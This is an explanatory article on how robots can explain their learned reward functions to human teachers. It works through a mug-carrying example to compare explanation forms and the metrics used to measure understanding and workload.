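# Complete Reward Explanations and User Workload in Human-Robot Teaching

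## What is a reward explanation, and why would a robot's teacher want one?

A reward explanation is anything a robot shows or tells a person to convey its reward function, the rule it uses to score situations and behaviour. Robots that learn a task from people build this rule from the teaching they receive. The rule can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices, because it is stored in software as a list of numbers and the teacher sees only the robot's movements. An explanation can show the teacher the whole rule, part of it, a summary of it, or behaviour that demonstrates it. The subject lies between human-robot interaction and explainable AI, which tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people who depend on them. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), planned and ran its central experiments between 2021 and 2024 to find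 out which explanations give people a good understanding of the reward function and how much mental work each kind requires.

### The mug task

Take a robot arm that must carry a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave this task first to a simulated arm and then to a real one with human teachers. A *state* is a description of the scene at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the objects around it. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state that the reward counts. There are four here: how upright the mug is, the horizontal distance from the gripper to the person, the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop, and the gripper's height above the table. Each feature has a *weight*, a number for how much it counts and in which direction. The reward of a state s is then

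R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + w₄φ₄(s)

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in that state and w is the list of weights. The weights below are illustrative, made up for the example and taken from no experiment. Every feature runs from 0 to 1.

| Feature | At 0 | At 1 | Weight the teacher intends | Weight the robot has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright mug | on its side | vertical | 0.6 | 0.6 |
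| Distance to person | touching | far end of the table | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to laptop | directly above it | far end of the table | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Height above table | skimming the surface | full reach of the arm | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The robot has learned three weights correctly but gives the laptop no weight. Suppose it can move the mug slightly further from the person (from 0.5 to 0.6) by swinging it almost over the keyboard (from 0.5 to 0.1). Under the teacher's weights, the move gains 0.05 and loses 0.12, so it is worse overall. Under the robot's weights, it gains 0.05 and loses nothing, so the robot swings the coffee almost over the keyboard.

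A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, such as one crossing of the table, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot finds its policy by searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward. A teacher who sees only the weights has to do some version of that search unaided to work out what the robot will do.

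### How teaching turns into weights

The teacher can guide the robot's arm by hand as it carries the mug across. Inferring a reward from such demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual model assumes the teacher is good at the task but noisy, with the probability of demonstrating a trajectory τ proportional to exp(β w·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory and β measures how reliably the teacher picks high-reward paths. The robot then looks for the weights w that make the demonstrations most probable. If the demonstrated crossings stay farther from the person than its current weights predict, the robot increases the weight on that distance.

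The other common method asks less of the teacher's arms. The robot shows two trajectories, A and B, and the teacher picks one. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, taught the same mug task this way, using a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(teacher picks B) = exp(βR(B)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, called its *belief*, and updates it after every answer. It can also choose the question whose answer should narrow that distribution most.

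Neither method determines the weights exactly. Suppose trajectories A and B each have 21 recorded points, as in both mug studies, with the mug upright throughout and at the same height. A stays at 0.4 from the person and 0.5 from the laptop, while B stays at 0.8 from the person and 0.1 from the laptop. With β set to 1, the teacher's weights give B an advantage of 1.68 over the whole crossing, and so an 84 per cent chance that the teacher chooses it. The robot's mistaken weights give B an advantage of 4.2 and a chance of more than 98 per cent. If the teacher picks B, the choice therefore fits the wrong weights slightly better than the right ones. It is good evidence that the person matters more than the laptop, but it doesn't show whether the laptop matters at all. It also gives no information about uprightness or height, which were the same in both trajectories.

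Demonstrations have a similar gap. Merker and colleagues describe a teacher who concentrates on keeping the cup level and lets it pass the laptop at varying distances. To model this, they replace the single β with one value per feature, so each feature enters the formula as βᵢwᵢφᵢ. When the teacher ignores a feature, its βᵢ is close to zero, and every value of wᵢ makes the demonstrations equally probable. The robot then can't tell a teacher who doesn't care about the laptop from one who cares but was busy with the coffee. The same ambiguity can arise when the laptop is at the edge of the workspace, where no crossing comes near it. This ambiguity is one possible cause of the 0.0 in the table.

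More skilful demonstrations would not remove the difficulty either. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that many reward functions are generally consistent with the same optimal behaviour. In their simulations, a robot that expected flawless demonstrations learned less than one that expected slightly noisy ones, because many different sets of weights have the same best path.

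### Only the teacher knows the true reward

*Value alignment* is the problem of getting an artificial agent's objectives to match those of the people it works for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it as a two-player game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward given by the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. This gives the human a reason to act in ways that reveal it.

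Acting informatively differs from doing the task well, as their small example shows. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples and scores 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour can conclude only that staples are worth more, perhaps much more, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, they score 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to the person. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, demonstrations designed to teach also gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than expert ones, which tended to head for the best spot on the map and stay there.

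How informative a demonstration is depends on what the learner already has right. In the mug task, a tenth careful crossing with the cup held level teaches the robot nothing new, while one wide detour around the laptop would teach it more than all the others. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a human whose choices depend on the robot's current belief. In its kitchen example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits a turn. A robot that expects to be taught can infer that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, and it switches to soup. In simulations with four recipes and a fairly reliable human, the pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when human and robot ignored this kind of signalling.

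Those figures assume that the human, who cannot see the robot's belief directly, can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, with any error treated as noise in the human's choices. Real teachers find this harder. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) attributes two common failures, leaving situations out and repeating what the learner already knows, to teachers' poor estimates of the learner's ability. Yuan, Gao and colleagues tested the matter directly with 135 people in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). Each person commanded three robot scouts in a game where the scouts had to work out how much the commander valued saving time, exploring, collecting resources and investigating suspicious devices. One group of 45 saw only the scouts' proposed routes and accepted or rejected them. When asked at intervals what the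 scouts currently took the commander's values to be, this group was no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning, whereas groups that also got explanations improved.

The teacher also cannot wait for the learning to finish and then trust the result. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) observes that work in this tradition aims for the robot's values to converge on the human's eventually, but offers no way to check whether they have. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the resulting gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned.

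One remedy is for the robot to tell the teacher what it has learned. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argued that people may find it difficult or intractable to keep track of a robot's beliefs because human cognition is limited, and that feedback about the learned reward could help them teach faster. Sanneman and Shah (2023) later named this arrangement in a conference paper, *Transparent Value Alignment*. In a doctoral thesis of the same title, Sanneman (2023) describes it as a two-way process in which the human teaches, the robot infers, and the robot explains what it has inferred so that the human can teach the next thing better. In the mug example, the robot would display its four weights. The teacher would see a weight of 0.0 for the laptop, move the laptop to the middle of the table, and guide the arm around it.

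Some evidence suggests that this general kind of feedback works. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle game by giving it sets of three tokens. A teacher might say they intended to show "different shapes and colors" but then choose tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot would learn only about colour. People taught better when the feedback compared their stated intention with what the robot had learned than when they got feedback on performance or none at all. The robot in that game either had or lacked each concept, so the result supports reporting back in general but doesn't show how well people would cope with a list of weights.

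### What the report costs and what it might buy

A report on the reward takes effort to use because the teacher has to read it, remember it while handling the arm, and work out what to do differently. *Workload* is the mental resources a task demands relative to those a person has available, so the same four numbers create a higher workload for someone who is also minding a second machine. Habibian and colleagues note that improving awareness often increases workload. In a 2017 study they cite, denser feedback made people more aware of the situation but took more effort to process. Researchers usually measure that effort with a questionnaire called NASA-TLX. Sanneman reports the same tradeoff for rewards in particular, where direct and complete information comes with added workload.

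Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on what the teacher gains, and people tend to use the word "understanding" for three different benefits. One is *reward understanding* in the strict sense, which means the person's idea of the reward matches the actual one. A teacher who can recite the robot's weights after seeing the display has this kind of understanding.

To predict what the robot will do, the teacher must also work out the policy from the weights. That means seeing that a small gain in distance from the person is enough to make the robot carry the mug across the keyboard, and that a new table layout changes the calculation. Sanneman and Shah count this among the weaknesses of showing the whole reward, since people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. In a later factor analysis reported in Sanneman's thesis, several measures of agreement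 between people and agents separated into two components, one concerning features and weights and the other policies. People can also predict the robot's behavior without understanding its reward. Someone who has watched the arm make the same crossing twenty times may predict the next one perfectly without knowing how heavily the reward weights the laptop, but may get it wrong once somebody moves the laptop.

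Teaching quality is measured by *reward recovery*, or how well the reward the robot learns reproduces the one the teacher intended. Merker and colleagues scored it by taking the trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest and checking how good they were by the true weights. They collected ratings of understanding and workload separately. Their understanding items asked whether people saw the purpose of the robot's questions, which is different from knowing its reward.

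Yuan and colleagues compared three groups in one experiment. One saw only the scouts' proposals, another also got a brief reason for each, and a third got both the brief reasons and a full account of gains, drawbacks and changes in the scouts' estimates. People who got the full account understood the scouts' values clearly better than those who got only brief reasons, but the scouts learned the commanders' values about equally well from both groups. The researchers suggest that the game may have used up the attention people needed to act on the extra detail. They also note that accepting or rejecting three proposals allows only eight possible replies per round, so a commander with a rough idea of the scouts' values could often find the best one. If attention was the limit, a shorter explanation would have served these teachers better. If the small number of replies was the limit, the extra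 knowledge might have been more useful with a richer way to answer, such as physically guiding the robot's arm.

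## What forms can a reward explanation take, and how complete is each?

In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah sorted reward explanations into six forms. Three describe features: the full reward function, a subset of its features, and abstractions, which group features together. The other three show behaviour: trajectory demonstrations, policy summaries, and reward decomposition, which splits the value of an action into parts. Their 2022 paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a range of such explanations experimentally.

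The mug robot can illustrate all six forms. It learned weights of 0.6 for uprightness, 0.5 for the person, 0.0 for the laptop and −0.2 for height. The teacher intended 0.3 for the laptop, so a useful explanation would let the teacher notice that the learned weight was zero.

### Describing the features

The full reward function is the easiest explanation to produce because the software only has to print what it already stores. For the mug, that is a list of four weights that the teacher can read in a few seconds.

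One of the three weaknesses Sanneman and Shah identify in this display is that a reward can have more features than a person can hold in mind. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, mentions a system for the video game Dota 2 whose reward added up more than ten types of quantity, such as kills, deaths and net worth.

Another weakness is that features may mean nothing to a human reader. In Merker and colleagues' simulated mug task, each recorded point of a trajectory holds 109 numbers describing joint angles, positions and rotations. The researchers condensed these into four features that people can name. If a robot instead put a separate weight on each of the 109 numbers, it could explain its reward completely by displaying every weight, but the teacher would learn almost nothing.

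The remaining weakness is that working out a plan from the weights can be hard, even for the people who wrote the reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pacman with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. The agent that learned from these rewards without further weighting concentrated on normal pills, because the maze has so many of them. The researchers knew every number in the reward, yet they watched several full games before deciding what each agent preferred. The mug robot's weights can also mislead. Uprightness has the largest weight, but it doesn't affect the choice of route if the arm can keep the mug upright on every route.

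Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a good argument for looking at the reward anyway. They expect an agent's objectives to stay simpler than its methods, and the gap to widen as agents become more capable. In an example they borrow, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up. The argument favours the full display for a teacher who wants to check whether the robot has the right goal, but it doesn't help much with predicting the robot's next move.

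A subset shows only some of the features, and the rule for choosing them determines which errors a reader can find. Suppose the robot shows only its two largest weights, 0.6 for uprightness and 0.5 for distance to the person. The teacher then has to guess the weight for the laptop feature. A teacher who assumes the intended 0.3 would wrongly expect the robot to avoid the earlier swing over the keyboard.

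Merker and colleagues choose the subset by uncertainty instead. Their robot looks for relevant features whose values varied widely across the demonstrations and names them in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". This rule could well pick out the laptop, but the message doesn't include the feature's weight, so the teacher doesn't learn whether the robot currently ignores the laptop or stays much too far from it.

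Abstractions keep every feature but merge some of them. A designer might put the person and the laptop into one group called "keeping clear of things" and show the average of their weights, 0.25, beside 0.6 for uprightness and −0.2 for height. This shortens the explanation by only one line here, but would shorten it by ten if the table held nine more objects. However, 0.25 is the wrong weight for both the person and the laptop. A teacher who applied it to each would score the swing at −0.075 and make the same wrong prediction.

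The designer could have exposed the mistake by grouping people and equipment separately. The explanation for a table with ten gadgets on it would still need only two lines for distances, and the equipment line would show 0.0 if the robot ignored all the gadgets. This fits Sanneman's finding that an abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) generate the groups automatically in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*.

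### Showing behaviour

In a trajectory demonstration, the robot computes a good path under its learned reward and carries it out. The teacher sees the mug pass over the keyboard and knows something is wrong, but has to work out what. In the example, the swing gains 0.05 from the person and moves the mug 0.4 closer to the laptop, so any laptop weight between 0 and 0.125 would produce it. The teacher can't tell whether the robot ignores the laptop or gives it too little weight. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table, the crossing looks perfect and the teacher can't see that anything is wrong.

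Michaud and colleagues also note that an agent may behave badly either because its reward is bad or because it failed to find the policy that maximises a good reward. A teacher who saw the mug tip over might blame the reward's weight on uprightness when the motion planner was at fault.

A policy summary shows several moments instead of one crossing, and so needs a rule for choosing them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, based theirs on the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

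I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Amir and Amir illustrate importance with driving. Choosing between two turns is unimportant if the next one would take just as long, whereas missing a motorway exit causes a long delay. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and measures the importance of each state it meets. It adds clips until the summary is full, then replaces the least important one only when it finds a more important state. For their Pacman experiments, Amir and Amir simulated 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, with 10 of those states following the important one. After choosing a state, the algorithm ignored the next 50 states so that clips would not overlap.

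Because the most important moments can all look alike, Amir and Amir also made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. This leaves room for less important moments that differ from those already included.

In the mug example, the arm might be halfway across, between the person and the laptop. The laptop's lid is open, so going over the keyboard means lifting the mug from 0.3 to 0.4. The arm has three possible routes for its last ten recorded points, all with the mug upright. Going over the keyboard keeps the mug 0.6 from the person and 0.1 from the laptop. The middle route keeps it 0.5 from both, and the third keeps it 0.1 from the person and 0.9 from the laptop. With no discount for later rewards, the robot's action values for these routes are 8.2, 7.9 and 5.9. The importance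 is 2.3, mostly because the third route goes so near the person, and the clip would show the mug swinging over the keyboard.

Suppose the arm has passed the person and the only remaining choice is how closely to pass the laptop. Every option has the same value to this robot, so the importance is zero and the summary skips the moment. But to the teacher, ten points at 0.5 from the laptop instead of 0.1 are worth 1.2. The robot's mistake therefore causes the summary to omit the scene that would show that mistake most clearly. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the rule relies on the agent's own action values, so a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important.

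The worst action can also distort the measure. A robot arm can almost always turn the mug upside down, which would make almost every moment look important. Septon and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Pacman, where the agent ignores several redundant moves that always have low values. They therefore used the gap between the best action and the second best. For the mug at the halfway point, that gap is 0.3.

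People who watch a summary still have to infer the reward from the clips. Amir and Amir tested a different skill by asking people which of two Pacman agents they would choose to play for them. Someone can pick the stronger agent without knowing how it weighs pills against ghosts.

### Splitting an action value into parts

Reward decomposition explains a single decision, which is why it belongs with the forms that show behaviour even though it displays numbers. The designer first divides the reward into components with recognisable meanings, so that R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), where c stands for one component. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, this happens before the agent starts learning. The agent then learns a separate action value for each component, and these add up to the whole:

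Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

An interface usually shows the parts as bars. For the mug robot, each feature can be its own part, and the parts at the halfway point are as follows.

| Component | Over the keyboard | Middle route | Close to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright mug | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Distance to person | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Height above table | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
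| Total | 8.2 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The laptop contributes nothing even on the route that stays far from it, so an attentive teacher can spot the error. The other weights are harder to read because each feature's contribution also depends on how much of that feature the route contains. On the keyboard route, for example, uprightness contributes twice as much as distance to the person, although its weight is only a fifth larger.

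Juozapaitis and colleagues offer two ways to shorten such a chart. A *reward difference explanation* subtracts one action's components from another's. Comparing the keyboard route with the middle one leaves +0.5 for the person and −0.2 for height. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens the chart further when there are many components. It keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the chosen action's disadvantages combined, and the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show why each of those advantages is necessary. Here it keeps the person as the advantage and height as the disadvantage. Both charts omit the laptop or show it as zero, and a teacher may easily overlook a missing reason.

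An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), can learn the parts incorrectly because it trains each one as if it alone controlled the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small grid containing cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. In the cell next to the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall. HRA had estimated the gold value as if the agent would go for the gold next and the treasure value as if it would go for the treasure, so the sum counted both futures. Their own method chooses the action that is best overall and updates every part using that action. They proved that each part converges to its correct value when the agent stores its values in a table.

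Septon and colleagues nevertheless used HRA for their agents and described the decomposed values as a reflection of the agent's true decision-making. The grid experiment suggests that this description needs checking for each agent. HRA learned to play their games well enough, but good play does not guarantee that the bars describe the policy the agent follows.

When the parts are accurate, they can reveal flaws in an agent that its behaviour does not show. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 124 people without AI training examined an agent in a simple strategy game. The agent appeared never to attack its own side when it had an alternative, but it often predicted heavy penalties for attacking its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. Eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the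 reward bars. Most people who saw the bars did not mention it, so readers may still have to do a lot of work to interpret even an accurate chart.

A chart also covers only one state. Septon and colleagues addressed this by using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the states and drawing bars for each, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine decomposition with another method. Septon, Amitai and Amir point out that the bars also give the expected reward of an alternative action without showing the behaviour it would lead to, so the mug's teacher would see 7.9 for the middle route but not the route itself.

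### Completeness and directness

An explanation is *complete* if it omits nothing from the reward, and *direct* if it states the weights instead of leaving the reader to infer them. The full display has both properties, so the two are easy to confuse.

| Form | What the mug's teacher receives | Features covered | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward function | four features with their weights | all | stated |
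| Subset | uprightness 0.6, person 0.5 | two of four | stated for those two |
| Abstraction | uprightness 0.6, keeping clear 0.25, height −0.2 | all, with two merged | stated for each group |
| Trajectory demonstration | one crossing, over the keyboard | those that affect this crossing | inferred |
| Policy summary | a few clips of moments with a large gap in action values | those that affect the clips | inferred |
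| Reward decomposition | four parts for each route at one moment | all | inferred |

Showing the two largest weights states part of the reward directly but leaves out the other weights. Reward decomposition can be complete, but the teacher has to infer the weights from it. For example, on the keyboard route, distance to the person sums to 6.0 over ten points and contributes 3.0, so its weight must be 0.5. A teacher who knew the feature values could recover all four weights this way, though few would want to do the arithmetic while teaching.

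The robot's behaviour leaves a person with some uncertainty about its reward weights, just as a person's demonstrations do for a robot that is learning. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, since doubling every weight would not change the robot's best route. Uncertainty about whether the laptop weight is 0 or 0.1 matters more, because the difference may change the robot's behaviour on the next table.

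Anderson and colleagues draw a related distinction between completeness ("the whole truth") and *soundness* ("nothing but the truth"). The average of 0.25 for the person and the laptop covers both features but is sound for neither. A subset is sound but incomplete, because the weights it shows are correct but it omits others. The gaps in an incomplete explanation also tend to be hard to notice. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident. The researchers suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

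A study that compares the full display with a trajectory demonstration changes both completeness and directness, so it can't show which of them helped. Comparing the full display with a display of only some of the weights would isolate the effect of completeness.

### When the reward is a neural network

Many learned rewards are neural networks that take in an image or a long list of measurements and return a single number. Printing the network's parameters would technically be complete, but it would have all three weaknesses of the full display. Sanneman and Shah recommend explanations based on behaviour when people can't interpret the reward's features. Trajectory demonstrations need only a policy, and HIGHLIGHTS needs only a policy and its action values, so both still work with such rewards.

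An agent can appear to behave correctly even when its reward is faulty, as an experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows. They trained a network to reproduce the reward in a small grid game, where the agent earned 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. They examined the network with a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affect the output, and then tested the network on images they had altered by hand. When they removed the goal from the image, the network returned nearly 1. It had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible, which in training had happened only when the agent was standing on the goal. A policy trained on this faulty reward still scored almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even after the researchers added a second goal. Anyone watching would have seen the agent head for its goal. The researchers note that if the game had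 contained an object that erased all the goals, the same reward would have led the agent to that object instead.

A saliency map is the nearest equivalent to a feature subset for such a network. It shows which parts of the input the reward is sensitive to but not how the network uses them, which is why the altered images were necessary.

Reward decomposition is possible even when neural networks estimate the action values, as long as the reward has named parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained networks to land a simulated spacecraft and found from the bars that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model finds the meaningful components in a reward's program code and rewrites the code to return them separately. This requires code with recognisable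 parts, which a single network trained on human choices doesn't have.

Descriptions in human terms are still possible, but someone has to supply the terms. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) uses concepts that users specify to explain why an agent with an inscrutable internal representation chose one course of action over another. For a mug robot with a neural reward, the teacher would have to come up with the concept "near the laptop" before an explanation could include it.

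*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) combines behaviour with numbers by showing two trajectories and the reward each receives. If two crossings differed only in their distance from the laptop and received the same reward, the teacher could conclude that this difference did not affect the reward in that situation, without knowing how the network computed it. The researchers tested the explanations on a second model in place of a human reader. The explanations improved the model's predictions of the reward for trajectories it had not seen, though the predictions remained imperfect. Because the test used a model, it did not measure the effort a person would need.

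## How are understanding and workload measured?

To compare explanations, researchers must measure what a person learned from each one and how hard they worked to learn it. Asking people whether they understood isn't enough, because a teacher who assumes the mug robot shares the intended weights will feel sure they understand but be wrong about the laptop. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah therefore proposed four tests whose answers researchers can check against the robot's actual reward.

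The idea has a precedent in research on *situation awareness*, a person's understanding of what is happening around them, to the extent their job requires it. A standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, pauses a simulation and asks people factual questions about it. Sanneman and colleagues treat the robot's reward as another part of the situation to ask about. Earlier research they cite linked situation awareness to task performance and error rates, whereas many measures of explanation quality have never been tested experimentally.

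### Four tests of reward understanding

In the *free response* test, people describe the reward in their own words. The mug's teacher might write, "It keeps the cup level, stays away from me and doesn't lift too high." The question contains no hints, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess. But answers are hard to mark. A researcher has to decide whether "careful with the coffee" refers to uprightness, and people may know about a feature but not think to mention it.

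In *feature sub-selection*, people pick out from a list the features that the reward counts. Suppose the list has the four mug features plus two decoys, the colour of the mug and the speed of the arm. The right answer is uprightness, distance to the person and height, because the laptop has zero weight in the robot's reward. One way to score this is to divide the number of correctly chosen features by the number that appear in either the person's answer or the right one. A teacher who ticks all four mug features then gets 3/4, and one who ticks the whole list gets 3/6. If wrong ticks weren't penalised, the second teacher would get full marks.

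In *preference elicitation*, the person sees two behaviours and chooses the one they think the robot's reward favours. This is the paired comparison from robot teaching with the roles reversed, since the person now predicts the robot's answer. The person's score depends heavily on which pairs are shown. For example, the mug robot values its three halfway routes at 8.2 (over the keyboard), 7.9 (middle) and 5.9 (close to the person). A teacher who believes the laptop weight is 0.3 would expect 8.5, 9.4 and 8.6. That teacher correctly predicts that the robot prefers the middle route to the one close to the person, but gets both comparisons involving the keyboard wrong.

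In the *best demonstration* test, people try to do the task as well as possible by the robot's standards. The teacher in the mug example would have to guide the arm over the keyboard, even if they disliked that route, because the robot scores it highest.

Free response and feature sub-selection test knowledge of the features. Preference elicitation and best demonstration test whether people can work out the behaviour that follows from the reward. Sanneman and Shah used a suite of assessments the following year in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*.

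### Scoring a ranking

Another way to test knowledge of the features is to ask people to rank them by importance. Sanneman and colleagues did this and scored the answers with a metric called *feature ranking*:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

W_GT is the set of pairwise rankings in the robot's reward, such as "A counts more than B", and W_H is the person's set. The score is the number of rankings in both sets divided by the number of distinct rankings across the two sets.

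If the robot ranks four features A, B, C, D, that order contains six pairwise rankings: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A person who answers A, B, D, C agrees with the first five but puts D over C. The two orders share five of seven distinct rankings, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. A completely reversed order scores 0.

The mug task produces this swap. The robot's features, ranked by the size of their weights, are uprightness (0.6), person (0.5), height (0.2) and laptop (0.0). A teacher who assumes the intended weights puts the laptop (0.3) above height and scores 0.71. The ranking ignores the minus sign on height because the question is about importance. If the researcher ranked the signed weights instead, height would come last for both the teacher and the robot, and the teacher would get a perfect score despite being wrong about the laptop.

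A ranking also leaves out the distances between weights. A teacher who thought the laptop weight was 0.19 would still place it last and score 1.

### Scoring a demonstration

Sanneman and colleagues score the best demonstration by *regret*, the reward a person gives up by not choosing the best path:

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

Here ξ* is the best possible path, ξ⁻ is the worst and ξ_H is the person's path, all scored with the robot's reward. If the best path scores 10, the worst −10 and the person's 6, the person has lost 4 points out of a possible 20, and the result is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

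The 2021 formula divides by the best score instead of the full range, so the same demonstration gets 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Readers therefore need to know which formula each study used before comparing results. The full range is the safer choice. Adding 30 points to every path would leave the robot's preferences and the full-range score of 0.8 unchanged, but it would raise the 2021 score from 0.6 to 36/40, or 0.9. If the best path scored 0, the 2021 formula would require dividing by zero.

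The full-range formula also has a weakness, because its result depends on how bad the worst path is. With the three routes above, the teacher who believes the laptop weight is 0.3 and chooses the middle route scores 1 − 0.3/2.3, or 0.87. If the arm could also carry the mug on its side close to the person, the worst route would be worth −0.1 and the same choice would score 0.96. That score suggests excellent understanding, even though the teacher has missed the one error in the robot's reward.

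Ranking several paths would expose the mistake more clearly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric that compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the reward's ranking. It is meant to check whether a reward captures what someone wants, but the same comparison can test what someone understands. The robot ranks the keyboard route first, then the middle route, then the one close to the person. The teacher expects the middle route first, then the one close to the person, then the keyboard route. The two rankings agree on only one of the three pairs.

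People can know every reward weight and still fail to find the best path, so a low score could reflect poor planning rather than poor understanding. To guard against this, Sanneman and colleagues ran pilot studies to make sure that participants could solve the tasks optimally, and showed everyone worked examples before the test.

### Why people can pass one test and fail another

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined whether measures of this kind reflect a single ability. Their study, the basis for the factor analysis in Sanneman's thesis, tested four metrics in a human-subject experiment and looked for groups of scores that rise and fall together. It found two components, called *feature alignment*, for features and weights, and *policy alignment*, for policies. If a single ability lay behind all the metrics, one component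 would have accounted for most of the differences between people.

In the mug task, a perfect feature ranking doesn't guarantee a high best demonstration score. The teacher who puts the laptop weight at 0.19 ranks the features perfectly, but that weight makes the middle route worth 8.85 and the keyboard route 8.39, so the teacher chooses the middle route. If those are the only two routes available, the best demonstration score is 0.

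Suppose another teacher believes the weights are 0.5 for the person, −0.2 for height, 0.02 for the laptop and 0.01 for uprightness. This teacher ranks the most important feature last and scores 3/9, or 0.33, on feature ranking. Their demonstration is still perfect. They keep the mug upright because tilting it gains nothing, and they take it over the keyboard because that route is best under their weights too. The error would show only in a task where keeping the mug level meant giving up something else, such as distance from the person.

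Sanneman and colleagues later used feature ranking and best demonstration, one metric from each group. In their colour-based task, less accurate explanations were associated with lower feature-ranking scores but not reliably with worse demonstrations. They suspect the complicated display was the reason. Using only one of the two metrics would have given a misleading picture of that task.

The factor analysis is good evidence that neither kind of test can replace the other. It doesn't show that people who score well on both will teach better, which has to be judged by reward recovery. Measures of reward recovery also have problems. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures researchers use to evaluate reward-learning algorithms and found that most fall into two classes. They showed, with a worst-case analysis and several examples, that both classes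 can fail to indicate how good the robot's learned behaviour is.

### Lucky guesses

People who have understood nothing still score above zero on most of these tests, by an amount that varies from test to test. On preference questions with two options, a guesser is right half the time and has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. Sanneman and Shah's score for that test does not correct for guessing.

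Ordering four features at random gives an average feature ranking score of about 0.37. Choosing among the three mug routes at random gives an average best demonstration score of 0.62, or 0.89 under the 2021 formula. A score of 0.6 is therefore well above chance for feature ranking but slightly below the 0.62 chance average for best demonstration.

The usual correction rescales a score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect answer stays at 1:

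corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

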